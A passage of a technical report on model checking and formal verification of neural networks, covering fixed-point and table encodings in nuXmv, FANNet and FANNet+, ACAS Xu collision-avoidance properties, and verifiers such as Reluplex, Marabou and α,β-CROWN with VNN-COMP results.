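| inactive | active | 6 − e − r | no input produces this pattern |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | yes, for example at e = 1, r = 4 |

The property is therefore false, and e = 1, r = 4 is a counterexample. In that state the aircraft is slightly too low but already climbing at the maximum rate, so the network's advice may be reasonable and the requirement too strict. The engineers in the flight guidance study often reached the same conclusion about their English requirements.

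Local robustness is another such invariant. At e = 3, r = 0, the network advises a climb. For δ = 1, the neighbouring inputs have e from 2 to 4 and r from −1 to 1, and the first property already covers all of them. For δ = 2, the neighbourhood includes e = 1, r = 2, where y is 0, so the network is not robust at that distance.

An engineer can also run the network on all 81 inputs in advance and write down only its advice:

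```
DEFINE
  climb := case
    e = -4 & r = -4 : FALSE;
    e = -4 & r = -3 : FALSE;
    -- 77 more rows
    e = 4 & r = 3 : TRUE;
    e = 4 & r = 4 : TRUE;
  esac;
```

The variables and the two properties stay the same. In condensed form, the rows are:

| e | Values of r with advice to climb | Rows marked TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −3, −2 | none | 0 |
| −1 | −4 and −3 | 2 |
| 0 | −4 to −1 | 4 |
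| 1 | −4 to 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −4 to 3 | 8 |
| 3, 4 | all | 18 |

The table gives the same answers as the arithmetic and shows that the second property fails at four inputs: e = 1 with r = 2, 3 or 4, and e = 2 with r = 4. The table omits the hidden units. The second hidden unit is positive at only three inputs and never changes the advice, but the table would still have 81 rows if it did.

The table also omits y, so an engineer could not use it to check a property about the size of y. Likewise, a table of ACAS Xu advisories is enough to check P3 and P4, but checking P1 and P2 requires the scores.

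Both models cover only whole numbers. In nuXmv, the engineer could declare e and r as real numbers between −4 and 4 and keep the same arithmetic. The proof of the first property would still work, since it doesn't depend on e and r being whole numbers. Other properties hold only for whole numbers. For example, "whenever the network advises a climb, y is at least 1" is true for all 81 whole-number pairs but false at e = 0.5, r = 0.5, where y is 0.5.

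### Float, fixed-point and table encodings

The weights of a trained network are rarely small whole numbers, so NuSMV's finite types cannot hold them directly. nuXmv's real numbers can, and they include constants such as 1.66 and 2/3 (*nuXmv introduction*, 2020). Neither tool has a type for floating-point numbers, which most software uses to run networks. A model must therefore either treat floating-point values as exact real numbers or reproduce their rounding bit by bit.

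In 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues tried three encodings of neural networks in BehaVerify, their tool for translating behaviour trees (controllers made of checks and actions arranged in a tree) into nuXmv models. The float encoding was so slow that they published no timings for it, and they report that their other attempts to use real numbers performed very poorly.

The fixed-point encoding computes the network inside nuXmv and stores every number as an integer, as the Effector Blender team did. To illustrate, Serbinowska and colleagues multiply 1.5 by 0.32 using six digits, three of them after the point:

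1. The model stores 1.5 as 001500 and 0.32 as 000320.
2. Their product is 480000. Both factors were 1,000 times too large, so the product is a million times too large.
3. Shifting the digits three places to the right gives 000480, which represents 0.48.

With four digits after the point, 1.5 and 0.32 would be stored as 015000 and 003200. Their product, 48,000,000, does not fit into six digits. If the model kept only the last six, the result would be 0 instead of 0.48. Users of BehaVerify must choose enough digits to prevent overflow. Otherwise, nuXmv may correctly prove a property of a function that differs from the network's.

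Without the shift, each layer would add more binary places. If the inputs and weights of an ACAS Xu network had 35 binary places each, the output would have 280 after seven rounds of multiplication. Shifting keeps the number of places constant but discards the lowest bits, so the model's result may differ slightly from the exact one.

One setting that Serbinowska and colleagues tested encodes each number in 100 bits, 35 of them after the binary point. Before the shift, a product has 70 bits after the point, which leaves 30 for the sign and the whole part, enough for values up to about 537 million. NuSMV limits bit vectors to 64 bits, so numbers this long require its successor, nuXmv, which removed the limit, according to Bozzano and colleagues.

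The table encoding works as in the altitude example. BehaVerify runs the network on every combination of inputs while it translates the model, and nuXmv receives only the results.

Serbinowska and colleagues compared fixed point and tables on a simulated drone that flies across a grid to a target. The network receives the positions of the drone and the target and outputs a direction. The table below shows how many seconds it took to prove that the drone never enters an obstacle on the smaller of two grids. These times include building the model.

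| Neurons | Fixed point, 100 bits | Fixed point, 140 bits | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.15 | 54.00 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 96.36 | 97.40 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 153.37 | 154.53 | 0.07 |

With fixed-point numbers, three times as many neurons took almost three times as long. Nearly all of that time went into building the model, and the check took about a hundredth of a second. The extra 40 bits made hardly any difference to the time, which surprised Serbinowska and colleagues. They recommend using more bits than necessary as a precaution against overflow. The extra bits may have added little time because every bit inside the network is a function of the same few input bits, so longer numbers add more BDDs without making each one much larger. The result may not hold for a network with a large input space.

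The table's weakness is its number of rows, which is the product of the numbers of values that the inputs can take:

$$\text{rows} = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

The larger drone grid had 6.25 million combinations, and nuXmv proved in 29 seconds that the drone avoids obstacles. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, 100 values per input would give ten billion rows. The number of rows only partly predicts the effort. Five ACAS Xu tables with fewer than half a million rows each took nuXmv longer to build than the single table for the larger drone grid.

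The current version, described in *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), can still write out the network's arithmetic over real numbers or bit vectors, but all the paper's experiments with networks use tables. A network with 1,000 neurons and four inputs of ten values each became a table of 10,000 rows, and nuXmv proved an invariant in less than a second. The encoding also affects which properties an engineer can check. Models with unbounded numbers need nuXmv's SMT-based commands, which accept invariants and LTL but not CTL.

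| | Real numbers | Fixed point | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another input with m values | one more variable | one more variable, possibly much larger BDDs | m times as many rows |
| More neurons | more ReLU cases for the solver | longer to build, roughly in proportion in the drone tests | same number of rows |
| More bits per number | not applicable, arithmetic is exact | little effect in the drone tests | more rows only if the inputs become finer |
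| What a proof covers | the exact mathematical function, for all inputs in the region | the network at the chosen precision | the computed outputs at the listed inputs |

These proofs do not automatically apply to the network on board an aircraft. A proof over real numbers does not account for rounding in the on-board computer. A fixed-point proof matches the aircraft only if its computer uses the same number of bits and rounds at the same points. Serbinowska and colleagues fill their tables with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks, so the entries include real floating-point rounding. Another processor or program could round differently and give different advice where two scores are almost equal. The tables also cover only the listed inputs, so they omit any measurement that falls between them unless the on-board software rounds it to a listed value before the network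 receives it.

*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) gets closer to the deployed network by checking its program code. The tool converts a network to C and passes it to ESBMC, a software model checker, which represents each fixed-point or floating-point operation at the chosen precision. They found that using more bits per number increased verification time only below 16 bits, and only for certain properties, which fits the results with the drone. They also use tables, but only for activation functions such as the sigmoid, which are hard to express for a solver. Each table covers a function of one number, so it does not grow with the number of network inputs, but its entries are approximate, with an error of up to 0.002 in the tables supplied with the tool.

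When the network is written as a table, a model checker is almost unnecessary for open-loop properties, because the program that fills the table could test them row by row. nuXmv becomes useful when the network's output affects what happens next. For example, whether the drone eventually reaches its target depends on a sequence of decisions, so it can't be checked one row at a time.

### FANNet and the noise around one input

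Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, wrote the network's arithmetic in nuXmv's language but let the inputs vary only around known examples. Their test case was medical, a network with 20 hidden units that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from five genetic measurements. Each input xᵢ receives noise of nᵢ per cent, where nᵢ is a whole number:

$$x'_i = x_i\left(1 + \frac{n_i}{100}\right), \qquad -\Delta \le n_i \le \Delta$$

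The method has three steps:

1. Without noise, nuXmv checks that the model gives the correct label for each test example. This can expose mistakes in the translation.
2. With a large Δ, it searches for noise that changes the label.
3. As long as it finds a counterexample, the engineer reduces Δ and repeats the search. The first Δ without one is the noise tolerance for that example.

Noise of up to 11 per cent did not change the label of any test example that the network had classified correctly. With five inputs and 23 possible values for each nᵢ, the check covers about 6.4 million combinations per example. It does not cover fractional values such as 10.5 per cent, so it shows local robustness only on a grid of points, not over the whole region.

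Naseer and colleagues also collected counterexamples by excluding each one from the property and running nuXmv again. In this collection, positive noise on one of the five inputs never changed the label, which suggested that the network was insensitive to it. A later, larger collection contained a few exceptions. To establish insensitivity, they would have had to state it as a property and prove it.

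FANNet's transition system has an initial state and one state for each pair of a noise combination and an output class. With n combinations and C classes,

$$\text{states} = 1 + nC, \qquad \text{transitions} = nC\,(nC + 1)$$

If two inputs each have noise of 0 or 1, n is 4, and with two classes the model has 9 states and 72 transitions. The network can't produce all of these states and transitions, because each noise combination leads to only one class.

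*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) shows how quickly the number grows. It applies FANNet to a 622-parameter network that predicts heart disease, with noise on four of the network's inputs.

| Noise | Combinations n | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 430 seconds |
| up to 2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | about 3.8 hours |
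| up to 10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | about 24 hours |

NuSMV has handled far larger hand-written models, so 388,963 states should not be a problem. The times also do not rise in proportion to the number of states. From the first row to the second, the states increase about eightfold and the time 32-fold, but from the second to the third, the states increase 311-fold and the time only about sixfold. The slowness evidently comes from the network's arithmetic. Running the network directly on all 194,481 combinations would take about 120 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer could do in roughly a second. In a comparison on the leukaemia network, exhaustive testing was faster than FANNet, although the time and memory that exhaustive testing needed grew more quickly with the noise range.

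### Do fewer states mean less work?

The 2023 version, FANNet+, no longer lists the noise combinations as separate states. The noise becomes a symbolic variable, and all states with the same output class merge into one. This leaves 1 + C states. Since the property only distinguishes correct from incorrect labels, two output states are enough for any number of classes, so the total falls to three, with six transitions. The limits on the noise move into the property:

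$$G\,\Phi_1 \;\vee\; F\,\neg\Phi_2$$

Φ₁ means that the label is correct, and Φ₂ means that the noise is within its limits. The property holds if the label is always correct or the noise exceeds its limits at some point. If the noise can stay constant from step to step, the property is equivalent to a simpler invariant: the label is correct whenever the noise is within its limits.

For the heart disease network with noise of up to 10 per cent, the time fell from more than 24 hours to about 15 seconds. Naseer and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 8,000 times across their two medical networks. The improvement is real, but the number of states does not explain it. The altitude network could also have just three states: start, climb and no climb. To find out whether "no climb" is reachable when e is at least 1, nuXmv would still have to determine whether any permitted e and r make y zero or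 negative, which was the original problem. In FANNet+, a wrong label is reachable exactly if

$$\exists\, \eta:\quad |\eta_i| \le \Delta_i \text{ for every } i \;\wedge\; F(x + \eta) \ne F(x)$$

where F is the whole network and η the noise. All the ReLUs are inside this formula. The three-state count simply leaves out the values of the noise, which NuSMV's usual definition would count if the noise were a state variable.

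The speed-up more likely came from handling many noise combinations at once, as a symbolic method can, whereas FANNet treated each one separately. In the altitude example, two inequalities covered every input with e ≥ 2 and r ≤ 1 because they fixed whether each of the two ReLUs was active. ReLUs often stay fixed in the same way when the noise around a single example is small. Over a wider region, more ReLUs can switch, and the solver's search can grow exponentially, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018).

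General-purpose solvers have performed poorly on aircraft networks written this way. Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else expression, like the `case` expressions above, and gave several solvers eight simple queries about ACAS Xu outputs. MathSAT, the SMT solver that nuXmv uses, answered two, in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours, and reached the four-hour limit on the other six. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, both of which would also affect a nuXmv model over real numbers.

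Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that moving the noise limits into the property makes it harder to check. They also found that symbolic inputs alone do not help when the input region is large, because the property with its limits may become too big for the model checker. The regions in P1 to P4 are much wider than a few per cent of noise around one patient's measurements, so Naseer and colleagues had to split the ACAS Xu input domain into smaller parts.

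## What did model checking show about collision avoidance networks?

Two research groups have run nuXmv on ACAS Xu networks. Naseer and colleagues used FANNet+ to check each of the 45 networks separately for violations of P1 to P4. They found many violations but could not prove any network safe. Serbinowska and colleagues put five of the networks into one model together with the rule that chooses among them, and one version also included the two aircraft. They proved some properties, but only for small sets of whole-number inputs.

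### Sampling at regular intervals

FANNet+ first checked each property at evenly spaced points in its input region. The check took a few seconds for each network and property and found no violations.

The spacing of the samples explains much of that. For P1 and P2, the step was 10,000 feet for the distance and 500 feet per second for both speeds. These properties cover only distances from about 55,948 feet to the networks' limit of 60,760, own speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds from 0 to 60. Each range is narrower than its step, so it contained only one sample, and only the two angles varied. For P4, only the direction of the intruder varied. The step listed for P3 is a billionth for every input. That would mean 300 billion values for distance alone, which is hard to reconcile with a check that took seconds.

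P2 later turned out to be false for most of the networks. Naseer and colleagues conclude that violations are too rare for regular sampling to find, but a grid with only one distance and one pair of speeds could easily miss common violations too.

### Random input segmentation

The second method, random input segmentation, lets one input vary freely and holds the other four at random values.

1. The program divides the range of each input into equal segments. For P2, there are three segments for the distance, four for each angle and two for each speed.
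2. It selects one input to vary over its whole range, for example the distance.
3. For each of the other four inputs, it picks a segment and draws a random value from it.
4. nuXmv checks whether any value of the free input violates the property while the other four stay fixed.
5. If nuXmv finds a violation, the search ends. Otherwise the program moves on to the next combination of segments.
6. When it has used every combination, it selects another input to vary and starts again.

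With the distance free, P2 has 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations of segments. Adding the searches with each of the other inputs free in turn gives 352. The searches don't depend on each other, so they could run in parallel on different processors.

The small altitude network from the previous section shows how this method can miss a violation. The property is that the network advises a climb whenever the altitude error e is at least 1. It covers 36 whole-number pairs of climb rate r and error e, and is false for four of them. Suppose each input has only one segment and the program draws r = 0 and e = 3. The first search holds r at 0 and tries every e from 1 to 4. The second holds e at 3 and tries all nine climb rates. The network advises a climb in all 12 cases, so the program finishes without a counterexample. One third of all possible draws miss the violations this way, and the rest find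 one.

More segments would help in this example, but the inputs of ACAS Xu are continuous. Each ACAS Xu search covers a single line through a five-dimensional region, so 352 searches leave almost all of the region unchecked. A search that finishes without finding a counterexample therefore does not prove the property, and FANNet+ never reports a property as proved. It reports a violation, a timeout, or "no counterexample found". If any search times out, the result for the whole property is a timeout.

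### Is the method sound?

Naseer and colleagues call the method sound but incomplete. They argue that it is sound because the inputs they check are a subset of the inputs that the property covers. This shows that any counterexample from the subset is real, so the method gives no false alarms, provided that the nuXmv model matches the network.

This report has so far used "sound" in a different sense, to mean that a verifier never reports a false property as proved. FANNet+ meets this definition only because it never reports anything as proved, and a program that always answered "unknown" would meet it too. A verifier that checked only a subset of inputs would be unsound if it treated finding no violations as proof for the whole region. Naseer acknowledges in the later dissertation, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks* (2025), that violations may remain among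 the inputs the method skips.

Random input segmentation is incomplete in a stronger sense than usual. Many incomplete verifiers can prove some true properties but not others, whereas random input segmentation can't prove any, however long it runs. Naseer and colleagues define falsification as a search for a counterexample that allows no conclusion if it finds none. By that definition, their method for ACAS Xu is falsification, even though it uses a model checker for each step.

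### Results for the 45 networks

For comparison, Naseer and colleagues also ran Reluplex and Marabou, two neural-network verifiers that can prove properties as well as refute them. All three tools had a two-hour limit. The counts in the table come from the results in the study's appendix.

| Property | Tool | Violation | Proved | No counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Reluplex | 0 | 21 | – | 24 |
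| P1 | Marabou | 0 | 28 | – | 17 |
| P1 | FANNet+ | 0 | – | 0 | 45 |
| P2 | Reluplex | 40 | 2 | – | 3 |
| P2 | Marabou | 34 | 1 | – | 10 |
| P2 | FANNet+ | 34 | – | 0 | 11 |
| P3 | Reluplex | 3 | 42 | – | 0 |
| P3 | Marabou | 3 | 42 | – | 0 |
| P3 | FANNet+ | 3 | – | 2 | 40 |
| P4 | Reluplex | 3 | 42 | – | 0 |
| P4 | Marabou | 3 | 42 | – | 0 |
| P4 | FANNet+ | 4 | – | 31 | 10 |

FANNet+ did best on P2, where it found violations in 34 networks, as many as Marabou. Each of these two tools found violations in three networks that the other missed. Reluplex found violations in the same 34 networks as FANNet+ and in six more. According to the appendix, FANNet+ found a counterexample within the time limit whenever Reluplex or Marabou did, but the appendix's table contradicts this for those six networks. The main text makes an exception for timeouts.

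A violation of P2 means that the network gives "clear of conflict" the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and much slower, so it advises a turn that the aircraft doesn't need. This defect is more likely to be a nuisance than to cause a collision.

FANNet+ produced no results on P1. No tool found a violation, and Marabou proved the property for 28 networks. For those 28, FANNet+ could at best have returned "no counterexample found", but it timed out first. It did almost as badly on P3.

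The timeouts are striking because each search covers only a single line. Along a line, a ReLU network is a chain of straight pieces, which an ordinary program could follow exactly from one end to the other. The difficulty probably comes from describing 300 ReLUs to a general-purpose solver, a task on which MathSAT had also failed in most of the tests by Katz and colleagues. Naseer and colleagues also used an old version of nuXmv. Their code page, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, lists version 1.1.1.

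Which networks each property applies to also affects how to read the table. The first part of each network's number gives the previous advisory, from 1 (clear of conflict) to 5 (strong right), and the second part gives one of nine values of τ, the time until loss of vertical separation. Katz and colleagues wrote P2 only for the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, but Naseer and colleagues checked it on all 45. Among the 36, Reluplex found 34 violations, FANNet+ 32 and Marabou 31.

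The effect on P3 and P4 is larger. All three tools found violations of both properties in networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9. These are the three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded, and "clear of conflict" can be a reasonable answer for them. That leaves one violation of P4 within the intended scope, which only FANNet+ reported.

### The disputed violation in network 2_2

Network 2_2 handles a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of one second. Reluplex and Marabou both proved property P4 for it, but FANNet+ reported a counterexample. If the counterexample is genuine, both proofs are wrong, which would be the study's most important finding.

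The reported input is:

| Quantity | Counterexample | Allowed by P4 |
|---|---|---|
| distance ρ | 1600 | 1500 to 1800 |
| direction of the intruder θ | 3 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| relative heading ψ | 0 | 0 |
| own speed | 1100 | at least 1000 |
| intruder speed | 720 | 700 to 800 |

Four of the values are within P4's limits, but θ is not, so P4 does not apply. P4's angles are in radians, and 3 radians is about 172 degrees, so the intruder would be almost directly behind. It is flying in the same direction and is 380 feet per second slower, so the aircraft are moving apart and "clear of conflict" would be the right advisory.

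Naseer and colleagues give no unit for the value, but it would fit if it were in degrees, since 3 degrees is 0.052 radians. The intruder would then be straight ahead and the ownship would reach it in a little over four seconds, so advising "clear of conflict" would be a serious error.

Naseer and colleagues write that they confirmed the counterexample with Maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou. This would mean that Marabou proved there was no violation and then confirmed one. There is no contradiction if they only ran the network on the printed numbers, with θ at 3 radians. The network would have correctly advised "clear of conflict", and the check would have appeared to succeed even though the input was outside the region.

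That is the simplest explanation, but no published work confirms it. The workshop version by Naseer and colleagues gives the same five numbers, and Naseer's dissertation repeats the claim without further evidence. Anyone with the network's weights could settle the question by converting 3 degrees to radians and running the network once. Until someone does, the violation is unconfirmed and is not good evidence that Reluplex or Marabou is unsound.

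### The source of the 8,000-fold speed-up

FANNet+ was up to 8,000 times faster than FANNet, the group's earlier tool, on the leukaemia network, where the average time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. This figure is not a comparison with Reluplex, Marabou or any other verifier.

No such ratio can be calculated for ACAS Xu because FANNet could not finish on these networks within 24 hours. Naseer and colleagues say they included Reluplex and Marabou to check whether the results agree, not to compare speed. They ran those two tools in a virtual machine, so the timeouts in the table do not measure either tool's best speed.

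FANNet+ also did not need nuXmv's ability to explore long sequences of steps. Naseer notes in the dissertation that runs of two states are enough to check these models completely, one in which the network starts and one in which it has an output. Some of the models that Serbinowska and colleagues built need longer runs.

### Five networks in a behaviour tree

Serbinowska and colleagues represented part of ACAS Xu as a behaviour tree. At each decision, the tree tries its five branches in order. The first branch checks whether the previous advisory was strong left. If so, it runs the network for that case and stores the new advisory. Otherwise the tree checks for strong right, weak left, weak right and finally clear of conflict. Both aircraft fly at the same fixed altitude, so τ is always zero and the model needs only five of the 45 networks.

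Each network enters nuXmv as a table of its outputs. Serbinowska and colleagues first used this model for a check similar to local robustness. The intruder is about 10,000 feet straight ahead and crosses at a right angle, and every input varies over a few whole numbers. They stated six properties:

| Previous advisory | Claimed next advisory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| clear of conflict | weak left | true |
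| strong left | weak left | true |
| weak left | weak left | true |
| weak right | weak right | true |
| strong right | weak right | true |
| clear of conflict | strong right | false |

An aircraft that is already turning therefore keeps turning the same way, at the gentler rate. The sixth property had to be false if the first was true, so it only tested whether nuXmv would report a violation.

They repeated the check with three input ranges of increasing size. Distances are in feet, angles in degrees, speeds in feet per second and times in seconds. Some of the published ranges contain misprints, so the ranges below are the ones that match the published number of combinations.

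| Distance | θ | ψ | Own speed | Intruder speed | Combinations | Translation | Building the model | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,975 to 10,025 | −1 to 1 | 89 to 91 | 495 to 500 | 700 to 705 | 16,524 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 9,950 to 10,050 | −1 to 1 | 89 to 91 | 495 to 505 | 695 to 705 | 109,989 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| 9,925 to 10,075 | −2 to 2 | 88 to 92 | 495 to 505 | 695 to 705 | 456,775 | 38.3 | 115.3 | stopped after 10 minutes |

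In the last row, the translator ran five networks on 456,775 inputs each, or almost 2.3 million runs, in 38 seconds. By then it had every advisory that the six properties mention, and a simple loop could have compared them. nuXmv then took nearly two minutes to build a model from the same information, and it failed to check that model after more than ten minutes.

Serbinowska and colleagues suspect that this was harder for nuXmv than the larger drone table because five separate tables all set the same variable.

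The proofs also cover very little of the networks' full input space. The second row is the largest case nuXmv finished, and its ranges enclose about four trillionths of that space. Even inside those ranges, the proof applies only to whole numbers, so it does not cover an intruder at 10,000.5 feet or one half a degree to the left. Serbinowska and colleagues call the result a mimicry of local robustness.

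### The drone on a grid

The drone model from the previous section better shows what nuXmv can add. Its network was trained on data from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The behaviour tree requests a new target when the drone reaches its current one, or when the network advises no movement because it finds no path there.

Besides the invariant that the drone never enters an obstacle, Serbinowska and colleagues checked a liveness property in CTL:

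$$AG\,\bigl(\text{target in an obstacle} \;\vee\; AF\,(\text{drone at target})\bigr)$$

It requires the drone to reach every target that is not inside an obstacle.

For a network with 300 neurons on the smaller grid, the liveness check took 154 seconds with 100-bit fixed-point numbers and 151 seconds with 140-bit numbers, about as long as the invariant check. With a table, the liveness check took 0.19 seconds.

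On the larger grid, whose 6.25 million combinations correspond to 50 by 50 squares, nuXmv proved the invariant in 29 seconds, but Serbinowska and colleagues stopped the liveness check after an hour without a result. Both checks used the same model and table, so the number of network inputs was not the obstacle. To prove the liveness property, nuXmv has to show that no run can go on forever without reaching the target, whereas the invariant concerns only which states are reachable.

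These first networks made no mistakes. Serbinowska and colleagues also tried networks with errors, and nuXmv returned a run violating each requirement. In one run, the drone flies into an obstacle, and in the other, it gets stuck and never reaches its target.

### Two aircraft in a closed loop

Serbinowska and colleagues also built a closed-loop version of the ACAS Xu model. It stores the positions of both aircraft and updates them from the aircraft's headings and speeds. After each update, the tree selects a network, whose advisory changes the ownship's heading for the next step. nuXmv proved the requirement that the aircraft always stay at least 200 feet apart. The translation took about 2 seconds, building the model took 40, and the check took 9.

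The proof holds for the model, but the model is too coarse to support a conclusion about real aircraft, as Serbinowska and colleagues acknowledge:

- **Time.** The model calls the networks and checks the distance only every six seconds. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 500 feet per second each cover 6,000 feet between them in that time. They could be 3,000 feet apart at one check, collide three seconds later and be 3,000 feet apart again at the next. The requirement would hold throughout.
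- **Position.** The model rounds positions heavily. Rounding can move an aircraft away from danger as easily as towards it, so a safe distance in the model does not guarantee a safe distance between the exact positions.
- **Motion.** The aircraft change heading instantly, whereas a real aircraft needs time to begin a turn.
- **Distance.** The 200-foot limit is lower than the 500 feet that define a near midair collision. Two aircraft at the same altitude could pass 300 feet apart without violating the requirement.

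The first two problems could hide a collision even if the networks and the aircraft behaved exactly as the model assumes. The result therefore shows that nuXmv can handle a closed loop with five real ACAS Xu networks, but it does not show that the networks keep aircraft apart. Serbinowska and colleagues say even this took aggressive simplification, and the closed loop was much harder to check than the robustness model.

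Later work by the two groups has not gone much further with aircraft networks. The dissertation on BehaVerify, *On Behavior Trees and their Verification*, uses the same simplified ACAS Xu with five networks. Naseer later replaced nuXmv with Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely noise is to change the leukaemia network's output. Naseer then developed a statistical method that samples inputs and produces confidence intervals instead of proofs.

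Serbinowska and colleagues suggest using a verifier built for neural networks to prove conditions on each network's inputs and outputs. nuXmv would then check the surrounding behaviour tree using only those conditions, so it would no longer need a table with a row for every input.

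## What can verifiers built for neural networks prove?

Verifiers built for neural networks check open-loop properties and use the fact that every ReLU is linear on either side of zero. On ACAS Xu, such tools now take seconds to resolve queries on which FANNet+ timed out.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Verifying ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, so any known complete method may need exponential time in the worst case. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only when it cannot make progress otherwise, whereas a naive method would split every ReLU at the start.

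Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a value. While some variable is outside its limits, simplex adjusts that variable and others so that all the equations still hold. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its weighted sum s and its output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, s).

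The small altitude network shows how this works. As before, e is the altitude error, r is the climb rate, and the network advises a climb if y is positive:

$$y = h_1 - h_2, \qquad h_1 = \max(0,\,2e-r), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,e+r-6)$$

To refute the false requirement "advise a climb whenever e ≥ 1", Reluplex looks for values with e ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0. In simplified form, the search could go like this:

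1. It starts with e = 1, r = 0 and both outputs at 0, so y = 0. All the linear conditions hold, but the first ReLU's sum is 2, so its output should be 2 as well.
2. It sets h₁ to 2. Now y is 2, which is too high.
3. Simplex lowers y to 0 by raising h₂ to 2. But the second ReLU's sum is −5, so its output should be 0. Correcting this makes y too high again.
4. After a few such repairs, Reluplex splits the first ReLU. In the inactive case, h₁ is 0 and 2e − r must be at most 0, so simplex raises r to 2.
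5. With e = 1, r = 2 and both outputs at 0, everything fits. This is a real counterexample.

Reluplex never had to split the second ReLU. If every case had ended in a contradiction, the requirement would have been proved. The method also derives bounds on the variables, which often show that a ReLU can only be active or can only be inactive.

The original ACAS Xu queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, accepts more kinds of network and can divide its work among several processors. Reluplex and Marabou both still timed out on many of the P1 queries in the comparison by Naseer and colleagues.

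### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Many newer verifiers start by estimating the range of each unit's output, layer by layer. Suppose e is between 2 and 4 and r is between −4 and 3, and the network should always advise a climb. Interval arithmetic takes the worst case at each step:

$$2e - r \in [1, 12], \qquad e + r - 6 \in [-8, 1]$$

The first ReLU's output is therefore between 1 and 12, and the second's is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives y between 0 and 12. This estimate includes 0, so it doesn't prove that y is positive. It isn't a counterexample either, because it may include values that y never takes.

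The verifier can divide the region and try again. Splitting at e = 3 is enough here:

| Region | First ReLU | Second ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ≤ e ≤ 3 | 1 to 10 | 0 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 ≤ e ≤ 4 | 3 to 12 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 12 |

Both lower bounds are positive, so the property holds for all real numbers in the region. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier discards each part where it can prove the property, splits the undecided parts further, and stops if it finds a counterexample.

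The verifier can also split on a ReLU instead of an input. If the second ReLU is inactive, y is 2e − r, which is at least 1. If it is active, y is e − 2r + 6, which is at least 2. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five, but verifiers usually split ReLUs for images, which have thousands of pixels. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the candidates as unstable neurons, whose weighted sum can be positive or negative within the region. The number of unstable neurons often matters more than the size of the network.

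### Linear bounds and the CROWN family

The interval estimate was loose because it treated the two ReLUs as independent. The first has its smallest output at e = 2 and the second has its largest at e = 4, but e cannot equal both at once. Linear bounds avoid some of this looseness by writing each limit as a formula in terms of the inputs.

In the undivided region, the first ReLU is always active, so its output is exactly 2e − r. The second is unstable, with a sum s between −8 and 1. A straight line from output 0 at s = −8 to output 1 at s = 1 never lies below the ReLU's graph, which gives

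$$h_2 \le \frac{s+8}{9} = \frac{e+r+2}{9}$$

and therefore

$$y \ge (2e - r) - \frac{e+r+2}{9} = \frac{17e - 10r - 2}{9}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at e = 2, r = 3, where it equals 2/9. This proves the property without any split.

For an unstable ReLU whose sum is between l and u, the general form is

$$\alpha s \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

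Any slope α in this range gives a valid lower bound, but some slopes give a tighter final result. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes with the same kind of gradient calculation used to train networks.

Its extension β-CROWN makes better use of splits. In the case where the second ReLU is active, e + r − 6 cannot be negative. Subtracting a non-negative multiple of it from y can therefore only lower the value:

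$$y \ge e - 2r + 6 - \beta\,(e + r - 6), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

With β = 0, the lower bound over the region is 2. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 12 − 3r and the bound rises to 3, the true minimum for this case. The verifier adjusts α and β together.

These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and the verifier can process many parts of the region at once. The leading tool of this family, α,β-CROWN, combines both methods with branch and bound. Engineers can run it on ACAS Xu from MATLAB R2026a or later, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

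### What the annual competition shows

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers, has been held every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries, which test properties P1 to P4 on all 45 networks and six further properties on one network each. In 2025, each query had a time limit of 116 seconds. The times below include start-up.

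| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong | Usual time per query (s) | Start-up (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.9 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 6 to 9 | 6.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 6 to 20 | 5.9 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 0 | 6 to 80 | 6.0 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 0 | 11 to 20 | 10.9 |
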